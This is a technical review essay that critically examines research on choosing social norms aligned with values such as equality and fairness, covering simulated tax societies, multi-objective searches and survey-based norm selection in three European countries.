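| Norm | Shapley value for equality | Shapley value for fairness |
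|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Sum | 0.61 | 1.52 |

The sums equal the total improvement over the society without norms, 0.95 − 0.34 and 0.93 − (−0.59). For fairness, redistribution contributes about as much as detection and fines, although it affects everyone, not just evaders. This supports Montes and Sierra's interpretation that the norms punish evaders partly at the expense of honest agents.

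Their reading of the equality column is less convincing. Because taxes get nearly all the credit and redistribution almost none, they conclude that collecting taxes already narrows the wealth distribution, before anything is paid back. But if everyone pays roughly the same percentage of their wealth, relative wealth barely changes, and neither does the Gini index. For the five average agents in the table above, the index falls from 0.32 to 0.31 when they pay their taxes, and then to 0.21 when the money is redistributed.

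Redistribution gets little credit for equality because of the baseline used for comparison. "Removing" this norm replaces the optimised shares with equal ones, which are nearly the same, so the comparison never includes a society without equal payouts. Montes and Sierra require a baseline to leave everyone's wealth unchanged, and they admit they have no systematic method for finding one. Without taxes the fund is empty, so a baseline that assigned the whole fund to the richest group would also meet their condition. With that baseline, redistribution would get much of the credit for equality. A designer relying on the published figure might wrongly conclude that it hardly matters how the fund is paid out.

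### When adding a norm makes things worse

A normative system is monotone for a value if adding one of its norms never lowers alignment with that value, whichever of the other norms are already in place. Montes and Sierra tested this by checking every combination of norms. They found that the equality system is monotone, but the fairness system and the one optimised for both values are not.

They do not say which combinations break the rule for fairness, but introducing the fairness tax rates alone, with equal payouts and no detection, does. Honest agents then pay up to 72 per cent of their wealth per round, while evaders pay nothing and collect the same payout as everyone else. After ten rounds the evaders are the richest agents, and the fairness score has fallen from −0.59 to about −1.

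The other three norms have no effect on their own. Redistribution has no fund to distribute, detection finds evaders who owe no tax, and there is nobody to fine. So a designer who added norms one at a time, keeping only those that raised fairness, would add none of them, even though the four norms together reach 0.93. Montes and Sierra considered optimising one norm after another but advised against it, because it works only if the best system is monotone, and nobody can know that before finding it. If an authority adopts only part of a package of norms, or later repeals one, the remaining norms can also do worse than having none.

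Monotonicity also depends on the baseline. If the unregulated payout went entirely to the richest group, adding taxes alone would make the society less equal, and the equality system would no longer be monotone.

Finally, in a monotone system, a norm with a Shapley value of zero never makes a difference. In other systems, such a norm can help in some combinations and harm in others, with the effects cancelling out. Deleting it as useless could then change the result considerably.

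### Agents that never change their minds

Evaders in this society always evade and honest agents always pay, whatever the norms. Montes and Sierra chose this to keep the example simple. They say the method also works with agents that reason, and they expect the best norms to depend on how agents decide and what proportion of them decide each way.

The difference could be large. If the fine is a percentage of the evaded tax, evading tax costs less on average than paying it under both sets of norms. Even at the highest detection rate and fine that the search permits, an evader pays on average 0.5 × 2 = 1 times the tax, the same as an honest agent. Therefore, no normative system in the search gives an agent that compares average payments a reason to prefer paying.

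Suppose the honest agents work this out and all 200 become evaders. The poorest group still has only 40 places, so exactly a fifth of the evaders are in it, and the fairness score is −0.6 under every set of norms. This is almost the same as the score without norms. Montes and Sierra note that the formula would need changing if there were more than 40 evaders, but they treat the number of evaders as fixed. In a society of agents that respond to incentives, that number would depend on the norms.

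The agents also do no work, so a tax of 72 per cent discourages nobody from earning. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation in which agents do work. They gather materials, trade and build houses, and they learn by trial and error how to earn the most after tax for the least labour. A planner learns tax rates at the same time. The agents discovered ways to game the tax system, and the planner had to find rates that worked despite this. In one version with four agents, the planner's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 12 per cent compared with taxes set by a standard formula from economics.

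*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment, in which a language model plays 100 workers who choose how many hours to work. The results depended heavily on when the taxes were evaluated. When the planner revised the taxes before the workers had adapted to the previous ones, it reached less than 65 per cent of the best attainable welfare. With tax years of 128 steps, long enough for the workers to settle, it reached 90 per cent. The agents in Montes and Sierra's society don't adapt, so this problem doesn't arise in their search, but its scores are little evidence of how norms would perform in a society where people adapt.

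Even norms that suit responsive agents can fail when the incentives change. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) used an evolutionary search to find written rules for six language-model agents in a public goods game. Each agent can put tokens into a shared pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and divides equally. The search produced rules to contribute everything and punish anyone who does not. These rules scored 0.47 on the study's measure of stability, against 0.38 for rules the agents voted on. The researchers then lowered the multiplier to 0.75, so every contribution reduced the total number of tokens. The evolved rules still required full contributions and now scored worst, at 0.48, against 0.54 for the voted rules and 0.51 for no rules at all. The evolved rules' score had barely changed, but the alternatives had improved because agents under them were free to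 stop contributing.

### Norms outside the search

The tax search only adjusts 12 numbers, so it cannot produce a new kind of norm, such as exempting the honest poor, rewarding agents for paying on time or barring evaders from the payout. Barring evaders would be an obvious way to punish evasion without affecting anyone else. Montes and Sierra acknowledge the opposite problem, that even a few norms produce a very large search space.

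Searching over rules written in natural language relaxes this restriction by allowing a wider range of norms. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026), which preceded the public goods experiment, describes a small simulated society whose rules a language model rewrote over 30 rounds of evolution. The score rewarded productivity and survival and penalised conflict. The evolved rules scored 0.556, compared with 0.332 for rules that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in one attempt and 0.249 for general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest. The highest possible score was 0.6, because the simulation eliminates four of the six agents regardless of the rules, so a near-perfect score does not mean that most agents survived.

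Montes later wrote that the tax method has a "major limitation" because adding a norm means running everything again. Her answer was the Action Situation Language, in which a designer writes rules of the form "if a condition holds, then a consequence follows" and gives each a priority. A new rule with a higher priority overrides older ones, so the designer doesn't have to rewrite them. A program turns the rules into a game and predicts what strategic players would do, so the agents now respond to the norms too.

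Montes tried the new language on an example with two fishers, Alice and Bob, who may want the same fishing spot. The default rules score 0.50 by Alice's formula for equality, giving the spot to whoever arrives first scores 0.76, and giving it to whoever announces a claim first scores 0.84. The same three sets of rules score −0.51, −0.15 and 0 by the formula that Alice attributes to Bob. The new language does not include the automatic search. Montes compared the candidate rules exhaustively, which is easy with three sets, and left the automation to future work.

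## The same tax society with conflicting values

The search produced one set of norms for equality and another for fairness, but a government can apply only one tax code at a time. Montes and Sierra therefore scored each set on the value its search had ignored. The equality norms score −0.28 on fairness. The fairness norms score 0.60 on equality, because they move so much money that they narrow the wealth distribution as a side effect.

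Montes and Sierra then looked for compromises by maximising the product of the two scores and, separately, by maximising whichever score is lower. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*, instead computed a set of trade-offs and chose among them afterwards. The table shows the four sets of norms that Montes and Sierra found.

| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness | Product | Lower score |
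|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

Montes and Sierra call values compatible to degree d under a set of norms if each scores at least d. The last column therefore gives the highest degree of compatibility under each set. Equality and fairness are compatible to degree 0.60 under the fairness norms but only −0.28 under the equality norms.

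So compatibility depends on the norms as well as the values, and here it seems to depend mostly on the norms. Suppose every honest agent owned 100 and every evader 99. All the evaders would be in the poorest fifth, so the fairness score would be 1, and the equality score would be 0.999. The two formulas hardly conflict with each other, and the conflict comes from norms that treat everyone in a wealth group alike.

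### Multiplying the scores

The product rule is meant to reward norms only if they promote both values:

$$F=\begin{cases}-f_{\text{eq}}\,f_{\text{fair}} & \text{if both scores are negative}\\ \;\;\,f_{\text{eq}}\,f_{\text{fair}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Without the minus sign in the first line, a society that did badly on both values would get a positive score. But the rule still goes wrong when only one score is negative, because a higher positive score then makes the product more negative. The society without norms scores 0.34 for equality and −0.59 for fairness, and the society with the equality norms does better on both. Yet the rule ranks the better society lower, because its product is −0.26, while Montes and Sierra report −0.22 for the society without norms. This does not affect the final result, where both scores are positive, but it can steer the search toward worse candidates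 along the way.

The best product the search found was 0.66. Two scores of 0.81 would give the same product, so the drop from 0.95 and 0.93 is smaller than it seems. The figure is probably a little too high, since a search that keeps the highest of many noisy estimates tends to overstate it. The separate scores of 0.71 and 0.88 multiply to 0.62. An average of products can differ from a product of averages, but the Shapley values that Montes and Sierra print for these norms also add up to an improvement of only 0.83 over the society without norms, which would put the score at 0.61.

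The tax rates have a Shapley value of 0.00. Because the system is not monotone, this does not mean that taxes are useless. Without them, the score would fall back to −0.22, provided the fine is a percentage of the evaded tax.

The product rule gives more weight to the value with the lower score. Near the optimum, a gain of 0.01 in equality makes up for a loss of about 0.012 in fairness. Nobody chose this ratio; it follows from where zero lies on the scales, and Montes and Sierra picked the range from −1 to 1 for convenience. Suppose norms A score 0.1 and 0.9 on the two values, and norms B score 0.3 and 0.4. B has the higher product, 0.12 against 0.09. If the designer scores both values from 0 to 1 instead, so that a score of x becomes (x + 1)/2, A has the higher product, 0.52 against 0.46. Zero on the original scale is supposed to mean neutral, so a designer who uses the product should be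 ready to defend the view that a Gini index of 0.5 is neither good nor bad for equality.

### Maximising the lower score

The other compromise maximises the degree of compatibility itself:

$$N^{\ddagger}=\arg\max_{N}\;\min_{v\in V}\;\mathrm{Algn}(N,v)$$

The search found norms that score 0.74 on both values. They have the highest fine of the four sets, 85 per cent, and a detection rate of 45 per cent per round. Yet they score lower on fairness than the product norms, which have a fine of 77 per cent and a detection rate of only 31 per cent. Montes and Sierra take this as further evidence that the penalties are not what makes evaders poor.

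As under the fairness norms, the evaders seem to be poor because of how the norms treat the whole bottom group. That group pays a tax of 4 per cent and receives 3 per cent of the fund, so little money goes in or out. If we follow the average member of each group through one round, as before, the poorest goes from 10 to about 14, while the other four end up with between 50 and 69. In the run that Montes and Sierra plot, the society splits into people above 50 and people below, and all the evaders are below. These norms also hold back honest people who start in the poorest fifth, and combining the two scores cannot correct this because neither score measures it.

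Taking the lower score also makes the substantial assumption that equal scores are equally good. A Gini index of 0.13, which scores 0.74 for equality, would then be exactly as desirable as having 87 per cent of evaders in the poorest fifth, which scores 0.74 for fairness. A designer might prefer to measure progress from the society without norms. By that standard, the norms achieve 61 per cent of the possible improvement in equality and 84 per cent in fairness, so the search should have increased equality further.

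The rule also makes a less visible assumption by comparing averages over 500 simulated runs. Suppose that norms lead to scores of 1 for equality and 0 for fairness in half of the runs, and 0 for equality and 1 for fairness in the other half. Both averages are 0.5, so the values count as compatible to degree 0.5, although one of them scores 0 in every run. Montes and Sierra point out that averaging first and taking the minimum first give different results. A real society runs only once, so taking the minimum within each run seems closer to what people would mean by a compromise.

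### Keeping all the trade-offs

One set of norms Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. A set is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative dominates it, and the scores of all Pareto-optimal sets form the Pareto front. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses the same definitions for training language models on several objectives.

In the table, equality falls and fairness rises at each step from the equality norms to the lower-score norms, the product norms and the fairness norms, so none of the four sets dominates another. All four dominate the society without norms. The product norms, with scores of 0.71 and 0.88, would dominate a fifth set with scores of 0.70 and 0.80, so a designer could discard that set without deciding how much equality is worth in terms of fairness.

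Maximising the lower score gives a slightly weaker guarantee. It ensures that no available norms do better on both values at once, but norms that score 0.74 and 0.90 would tie with norms that score 0.74 on both, so the search might return the worse set of norms. Montes and Sierra describe the two ideas as analogous but not identical.

Dominance avoids exchange rates but leaves most comparisons undecided. It does not rank a set of norms that is 0.5 better on equality above one that is 0.001 better on fairness. The result also depends on which values are on the list. Each added value gives a set of norms another way to avoid being dominated, and with enough values almost every set is Pareto-optimal. Someone still has to pick one point on the front, and that choice requires the same judgement that the other two methods build into a formula.

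A common way to choose between sets of norms is to maximise a weighted sum of their scores. For the four sets in the table, the fairness norms win if equality has less than about 31 per cent of the weight, the product norms win from there to about 82 per cent, and the equality norms win above about 83 per cent. The lower-score norms win only between the product and equality norms, in a range of weights narrower than the rounding error in the scores. A designer who tried weights in steps of 10 per cent would miss them, even though they are the best of the four by another reasonable rule. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects more generally to the assumption that conflicting values can be reduced to a weighted sum.

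### How NOVA works

Riad and colleagues call their model NOVA, for Norms Optimisation and Value Alignment. It is unrelated to the *Nova* of Aydoğan, Kafali and colleagues (2021), in which agents with conflicting requirements, such as privacy and national security, negotiate over a set of norms. NOVA uses the tax society. It treats each value as an objective to maximise and the 12 numbers in the norms as the variables. The government collects the values of all groups, adds its own, and runs an evolutionary algorithm that returns many sets of norms, ideally all Pareto-optimal. The citizens then vote on them.

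Riad and colleagues tested two versions of the problem. One has only equality and fairness. The other has five objectives, which they assign as follows:

| Holder | Objective |
|---|---|
| Government | Equality, by the same Gini formula |
| Poorest group | A low tax rate for the poorest group |
| Second group | None |
| Middle group | Fairness, by the same formula |
| Fourth group | The fourth group's gain as a share of the common fund |
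| Richest group | The richest group's share of all wealth |

They ran four algorithms, NSGA-II, SPEA2, MOMBI2 and MOEA/DD, 30 times each on each problem. One of their two measures was hypervolume, the size of the region between the solutions an algorithm finds and a worst-case point, where larger is better. With two values, NSGA-II averaged 0.90, and SPEA2 and MOEA/DD, both at 0.86, were statistically tied with it. MOMBI2 averaged 0.03 because it mostly returned dominated solutions. With five values, MOEA/DD (0.39) and MOMBI2 (0.38) scored higher than SPEA2 (0.34) and NSGA-II (0.32). So a designer who picks an algorithm because it worked on a smaller problem may leave the citizens with a poor set of norms to vote on.

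### NOVA's results

The main result is a set of norms that scores 0.86 for equality and 0.80 for fairness. Riad and colleagues conclude that NOVA did better than Montes and Sierra's search, even though NOVA promoted both values at once.

Riad and colleagues compared NOVA's result only with the 2021 norms, each optimised for a single value. The compromises that Montes and Sierra published in 2022 are a more relevant comparison, and at face value NOVA's result holds up well against them too. It dominates the lower-score norms (0.74 and 0.74), and neither it nor the product norms (0.71 and 0.88) dominates the other. NOVA's second two-value solution is less impressive, at 0.93 for equality and 0 for fairness. Riad and colleagues list the older equality norms at 0.95 and 0, which would dominate it, but the fairness score of those norms is actually −0.28, so they don't.

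The larger problem is that the norms break the model's rules. Riad and colleagues, like Montes and Sierra, state that the five shares of the fund must add up to 100 per cent and that the chance of detection cannot exceed 50 per cent.

| NOVA's solution | Equality | Fairness | Sum of the shares | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two values, main result | 0.86 | 0.80 | 276% | 92% |
| Two values, second result | 0.93 | 0 | 269% | 99.9% |
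| Five values | 0.76 | 0.80 | 372% | 96% |

All four of Montes and Sierra's sets respect both limits. If the government really paid out 276 per cent of the fund, it would be creating money. The total wealth of our five average agents would rise from 250 to about 534 in one round. This would reduce inequality without anyone having to give up much, because the new money would be shared out fairly equally. Catching 92 per cent of evaders per round would also make fairness easier to achieve.

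One possible explanation is that the printed numbers are raw values that the program rescales before using them. The shares in the main result would then be 19, 25, 17, 19 and 20 per cent, and a detection rate of 92 per cent could mean 92 per cent of the permitted range, which is an actual rate of 46 per cent. But the paper does not mention any rescaling, and one figure is inconsistent with both the printed and the rescaled shares. In the five-value solution, the paper reports that the fourth group gains 1.05 times the fund. Even before tax, its printed share of 77 per cent would give it at most 0.81 times the fund after the 5 per cent growth, and a rescaled share would give it only about 0.22 times the fund.

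Other versions of the paper do not resolve this. The October 2023 version of *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* has the same numbers and the same limits. In a May 2023 version, Riad and colleagues repeat the limits but do not print any norms. That version also reports fairness scores of up to 7 on a scale that ends at 1. A bug could explain this. NOVA draws a random number of evaders, whereas Montes and Sierra always have ten. If 40 evaders filled the poorest group and the program still divided by ten, the formula would give 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. If this guess is right, the search was partly rewarded for having more evaders.

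The results therefore cannot be compared directly with those of the earlier work. The number of evaders differs, the norms as printed lie outside the space that Montes and Sierra searched, and it is unclear whether the fairness scores mean the same thing. NOVA may well have found better compromises, but these numbers are not enough to establish that.

One result in the May version fits the earlier point about the two formulas. The solution with the highest fairness also scored 0.9999 for equality. Riad and colleagues explain that there are so few evaders that pushing them all into the poorest group barely affects equality. This is weak evidence, given the doubts about the fairness scores, but the reasoning is sound and suggests that 0.74 is not the upper limit on how compatible these values can be.

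### A vote that leaves out the values

The May version left the choice to a decision-maker. In the later one, 200 citizens vote, but they don't use the objectives in the table above. Riad and colleagues have each citizen pick a norm at random and vote for the solution in which that norm has the highest number. Citizens who pick taxes or payouts look at the figure for their own group. A member of the poorest group, whose stated objective is a low tax rate, may therefore vote according to the size of the fine. If we take the printed formula literally, a member of that group who picks taxes votes for the highest tax on the poorest.

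If citizens pick evenly among the four norms, about 50 care most about detection, and they all favour the solution with the highest detection rate. Another 50 or so care most about the fine, and they all favour the solution with the highest fine. Those who pick taxes split into five wealth groups of about ten voters each, as do those who pick payouts. The solutions with the highest detection rate or the highest fine therefore have a large advantage, whatever they do for equality or fairness. This might be why the winning solutions have such high detection rates.

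The five-value result looks odd from the citizens' point of view. The poorest group pays the highest tax rate, 71 per cent, although a low tax was its only objective. The second group, which has no objective, pays the lowest rate, 12 per cent.

It is also doubtful whether three of the five objectives are values. Riad and colleagues define values as standards that serve desirable objectives, and they count wealth among them. Someone can value prosperity in general, but the richest group's objective is to own as much as possible, which is an interest that nobody outside the group has a reason to share. Values in Schwartz's sense are also supposed to carry over from one situation to another, whereas citizens in the model change objectives when a change in wealth moves them to another group. A person who drops from the fifth group to the fourth stops caring about the rich group's share of wealth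 and starts caring about the fourth group's gains from the fund.

The distinction affects what people can learn from the Pareto front. When groups want larger shares of the same money, one group's gain is another's loss, and no division dominates any other. In the May version, the best solution for the richest group gave it 99.9 per cent of all wealth and scored −0.60 for equality, the Gini formula's result when a fifth of the population owns everything. This solution is on the front along with the most equal one, and Riad and colleagues gave all objectives the same priority. A method that treats a demand to own everything as another value to accommodate needs a way to rule out such demands before the search or the vote.

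### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent research on several values has largely turned from searching for norms to training agents. *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, 2025) proposes a single method for designing an organisation's protocols and training its members to respect its values. The method uses multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains an agent with a separate reward for each value. NOVA's groups had a weak point, which was that values were assigned by wealth. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by learning people's values from their preferences and clustering people by those values.

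*Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* (2025) and *VC-Soup* (2026) apply the idea to language models. Both start with separate copies of a model, each trained on one value, and combine them using a weighted sum of the parameter changes from training. These changes can interfere with one another, making the combined model worse on each value than the copy trained for it. Both papers propose ways to reduce this interference. The approach requires access to the model's parameters, which the host of an open system usually does not have.

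Other researchers replace weights with a ranking. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) revises a technique for making learning agents comply with norms. The original technique required designers to tune the weights by trial and error, which made it hard to enforce a hierarchy among the norms. The paper recasts the task as a multi-objective problem. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) construct environments in which an agent learns to respect several moral values while it pursues its own goal. What the agent learns depends on how the designer orders the values.

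With a strict ranking, the designer doesn't have to choose exact weights, but the ranking is a much stronger judgement than any of the rules above. If equality comes first in the tax society and fairness only breaks ties, the equality norms are chosen. They score 0.24 points higher on equality than the product norms but 1.16 points lower on fairness, and the ranking would still favour them if the gain in equality were only 0.01.

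## Choosing norms from survey answers in three countries

In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) score a norm by how a society judges the action that the norm regulates, and they take those judgements from an opinion survey. The designer does not have to invent a formula for each value or simulate the outcome of each set of norms, as the designer of the tax society did. Their test case covers two legal questions, adoption by homosexual couples and divorce, in Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic.

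### How the method scores a norm

Each candidate norm regulates one action. For each value v, the action has two scores from −1 to 1. α⁺ is how praiseworthy it is to perform the action in light of v, and α⁻ is how praiseworthy it is not to perform it. Negative scores express blame. The two scores cannot both be positive or both be negative, but one can be zero. For example, helping a stranger might have scores of 0.8 and 0, because helping is praiseworthy but not helping deserves no blame.

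The degree π to which a norm n promotes the value depends on these scores and on the type of norm:

$$\pi(v,n)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12(\alpha_v^+-\alpha_v^-) & \text{if } n \text{ obliges}\\[2pt] \epsilon\cdot\tfrac12(\alpha_v^+-\alpha_v^-) & \text{if } n \text{ permits}\\[2pt] -\tfrac12(\alpha_v^+-\alpha_v^-) & \text{if } n \text{ prohibits}\end{cases}$$

An obligation scores highest when the action is good to do and bad to skip. A prohibition on the same action always gets the opposite score. A permission gets a fraction ε of the obligation's score, and the decision-maker chooses ε between 0 and 1.

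The method also needs a ranking of the society's values, which it converts into weights r. In the example formula that Serramia and colleagues give, the least important value weighs 1 and every other value weighs one more than all the values below it together, so the weights are 1, 2, 4 and so on. The alignment score of a normative system Ω is then

$$va(\Omega)=\sum_{n\in\Omega}\sum_{v\in V}\pi(v,n)\,r(v)$$

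The chosen system may not contain incompatible norms, such as a permission and a prohibition of the same action. It also may not contain redundant ones, such as a duty for all travellers to fill in a form and the same duty for foreigners. Choosing the best system is an integer program, in which xᵢ is 1 if norm i is in the system and 0 if it is not:

$$\max\sum_i x_i\,va(\{n_i\})\qquad\text{subject to } x_i+x_j\le 1 \text{ for every incompatible or redundant pair}$$

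Standard software solves such programs. An earlier version of the method, from *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018), solved its hardest problems with 5,000 candidate norms in under five minutes on average. In that version, the decision-maker directly entered how far each norm promotes each value, and the program could also weigh the cost of the norms against a budget. One intended use was Parlement et Citoyens, a website where French citizens help to draft laws. By November 2017 it had collected 1,411 proposed articles in 11 consultations, too many for anyone to compare every combination by hand.

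### Judging actions or judging outcomes

Sierra and colleagues score the states of the world that a norm leads to, and Montes and Sierra describe their own approach as consequentialist. Serramia and colleagues instead score what people think of the action itself. This avoids having to model how agents will respond to the norm, which was the weakest part of the tax simulations. It also accounts for values that are about conduct, such as honesty. People who value honesty can judge an undiscovered lie wrong even if it leaves no trace in the final state of a society.

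The disadvantage is that the score does not depend on whether the norm works. Most people presumably think tax evasion is wrong, so a ban on it would score well whether the authority catches half of the evaders or none.

Each norm also adds the same amount to the total score whichever other norms are in force, so the total cannot represent norms that depend on each other, as taxes, detection and fines did in the tax society.

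Serramia and colleagues call their approach "inherently utilitarian". This is a little misleading, because a classical utilitarian adds up the effects on people's welfare and this method adds up approval. *Value-aligned AI*, by Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, makes nearly the same point. It says that the numerical method does not strictly implement consequentialism, since the method derives a norm's utility from its support for values.

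### Litter on the path

Serramia and colleagues illustrate the method with the public civility game. *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) had earlier used the game to study learning agents. Agents walk from one point to another and may find litter in their way. They can kick it aside or carry it to a bin. The relevant values are civility and timeliness. Each cell gives the score for performing the action, then the score for skipping it.

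| Action | Civility | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up litter in the way | 0.8, 0 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| Clean up all litter in sight | 1, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Kick litter aside | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The candidate norms are a duty to do the first action, a duty to do the second, and a permission to do the third (kicking), with ε = 1. Only one can be in force, because the two duties overlap and both are incompatible with the permission.

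For example, the duty to clean up litter that is in the way promotes civility by (0.8 − 0)/2 = 0.4 and timeliness by (−0.5 − 0.5)/2 = −0.5. If civility ranks first, it has a weight of 2 and timeliness has a weight of 1, so the norm scores 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. The other scores are calculated the same way.

| Norm | Civility first | Timeliness first |
|---|---|---|
| Must clean up litter in the way | **0.3** | −0.6 |
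| Must clean up all litter in sight | 0 | −1.5 |
| May kick litter aside | −1 | **1** |

So agents have to clean up the litter in their way if civility matters more, and may kick it aside if timeliness does.

The ranking alone does not determine which norms to choose. Serramia and colleagues write that there is no universal way to turn a ranking into weights, and here different weights lead to different norms even though civility always ranks first. If civility weighs more than timeliness but less than 1.25 times as much, all three norms have negative scores and the best choice is to have no norm. Between 1.25 and 5 times, agents must clean up the litter in their way. Above 5 times, they must clean up everything they can see.

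The list of candidate norms matters too. It did not include a ban on kicking litter, which would score 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 with civility first, more than any norm on the list. *Value-aligned norm selection* (Serramia Amoros, 2021), the doctoral thesis behind much of this work, includes a similar ban in another version of the game. With civility first, the best norm system in that version prohibits throwing litter aside and permits putting it in a bin. With timeliness first, it requires agents to throw litter aside. If the two values tie, it permits them to do so after checking that it is safe.

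In that version, putting litter in a bin is permitted but not obligatory, because the thesis uses a different promotion formula. The formula gives an obligation no credit when the action is good to do but not bad to skip, on the grounds that such actions go beyond duty. This seems a sensible refinement, but it makes whether agents *must* or *may* clean up depend on a technical choice that few citizens would know about.

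### The survey

The European Values Study has asked people across Europe about their values since 1981, in rounds nine years apart. Serramia and colleagues used the answers from 2017 and considered two values, religion and permissiveness. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They divided the respondents in each country into those who called religion important in their lives and those who did not. The share of the first group is the weight of religion, and the share of the second is the weight of permissiveness.
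2. They took each group's average answer to a question as the judgement of the corresponding value. For adoption, the question was whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). For divorce, it was how far divorce can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They converted both scales to the range from −1 to 1.
3. They scored a permission and a prohibition for each action and selected the best combination. They left out obligations, since nobody was proposing to make people adopt or divorce.

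| | Sweden | Albania | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion important | 371 (31%) | 1,029 (72%) | 374 (22%) |
| Religion not important | 818 (69%) | 400 (28%) | 1,361 (78%) |
| Adoption, judged by religion | 0.44 | −0.64 | −0.09 |
| Adoption, judged by permissiveness | 0.61 | −0.58 | 0.12 |
| Divorce, judged by religion | 0.56 | −0.33 | 0.01 |
| Divorce, judged by permissiveness | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.32 |

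The survey has no questions about *not* adopting or *not* divorcing, so Serramia and colleagues assumed that skipping an action is as bad as performing it is good. They also set ε to 1. With these assumptions, the degree to which a permission promotes a value equals the average answer in the table. For adoption in Sweden, the score is 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56. A prohibition has the same score with the opposite sign.

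| | Permit adoption | Permit divorce | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.56 | 0.70 | Permit both |
| Albania | −0.62 | −0.29 | Prohibit both |
| Czech Republic | 0.07 | 0.25 | Permit both |

Serramia and colleagues conclude that a ranking of values is not enough to choose norms. Permissiveness outranks religion in both Sweden and the Czech Republic, yet people in the two countries judge the same actions very differently. Religious Swedes judge adoption by homosexual couples far more favourably than non-religious Albanians do.

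### How firm the Czech result is

The score for permitting adoption in the Czech Republic is only 0.07, which is an average answer of about 2.85 on the original five-point scale, where 3 is neutral. If one respondent in six had moved one step towards disagreement, the recommendation would have been a ban. With 1,735 respondents, the margin is probably too large to be due to sampling error, but it is a small difference to use for deciding who may adopt a child.

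The result is less sensitive to how many people are religious. If both groups kept their present opinions, the religious share would have to rise from the survey's 22 per cent to more than 0.12/0.21, or about 57 per cent, for the score to turn negative. With the weights of 2 and 1 from the litter example, however, the recommendation would become a ban as soon as religious people were a majority, because 2 × (−0.09) + 0.12 = −0.06. In a country with these opinions and a religious share of 52 per cent, the two ways of weighting would produce opposite recommendations.

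The score is an average of opinions, so it can also differ from a majority vote if a small group objects strongly enough. Suppose the religious 22 per cent of Czechs had all given the most negative answer, −1, while the other 78 per cent leaned slightly the other way, with an average of 0.12. The score would be 0.22 × (−1) + 0.78 × 0.12, or about −0.13, and the recommendation would be a ban.

### What the answers measure

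The two values don't affect the scores in the survey case. The weights are the two groups' shares of the sample and the judgements are the groups' average answers, so each score is the average answer of the whole sample. Apart from the effect of respondents who skipped a question, the scores would be the same if nobody had been asked about religion.

The labels are also doubtful. In Albania, the value called permissiveness has a score of −0.58 for adoption, so it counts in favour of a ban. Serramia and colleagues regard this as a society's own interpretation of the value, but it seems more natural to say that many non-religious Albanians are not permissive. A value inferred from people's judgements of an action cannot be used to show that any of those judgements is mistaken. Serramia and colleagues say that they chose these values and assumptions only to illustrate the method, and that the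 general method would still work with different ones. This is fair, but any replacement would need some evidence of what people value apart from their opinion of the action in question.

The survey questions also don't match the laws closely. The adoption question is about parenting, and someone might doubt that homosexual couples are as good parents on average but still want the authorities to assess each couple individually. The mismatch is greater for divorce. The candidate norms permit or prohibit divorce *when it is justified*, and the recommendation for Albania is to prohibit it. The average Albanian answer was about 4.2 on the scale from never to always justified. Someone who answers 4 presumably thinks divorce is justified in some cases, but the calculation counts that answer as support for banning divorce in those cases. The reason is that the conversion treats 5.5, the middle of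 the scale, as the point between approval and disapproval.

### Many mediocre norms

Serramia and colleagues list several limits of their method. It may not be possible to quantify how good a norm is for a value, and the method assumes that the society's value system and the candidate norms are already known. They leave combining individual value systems to other research. The method is also less useful where norms emerge without a designer, because it can then only measure how well those norms fit the values.

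Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar had already described a problem with adding up scores in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (2020). Their example is an airport border in a country that ranks free movement above safety. One norm lets everybody cross freely. Three others promote safety by making travellers show a passport, pass a security check or fill in a customs form. If free movement weighs 2 and safety weighs 1, free crossing scores 2 and the three safety norms together score 3, so the country would get border controls even though it prefers free movement. In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia and colleagues call norms like these three "mediocre", because each does little for the most important values but enough of them together can outweigh a better norm.

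Their alternative uses no promotion scores. The decision-maker only states which values each norm promotes, and the method sorts the norms into ranked groups accordingly. Of two normative systems, the one with more norms in the top group wins, and the next group is counted only if there is a tie. In the border example, free crossing is in the top group and all the safety norms are in the second, so free crossing now wins however many safety norms there are.

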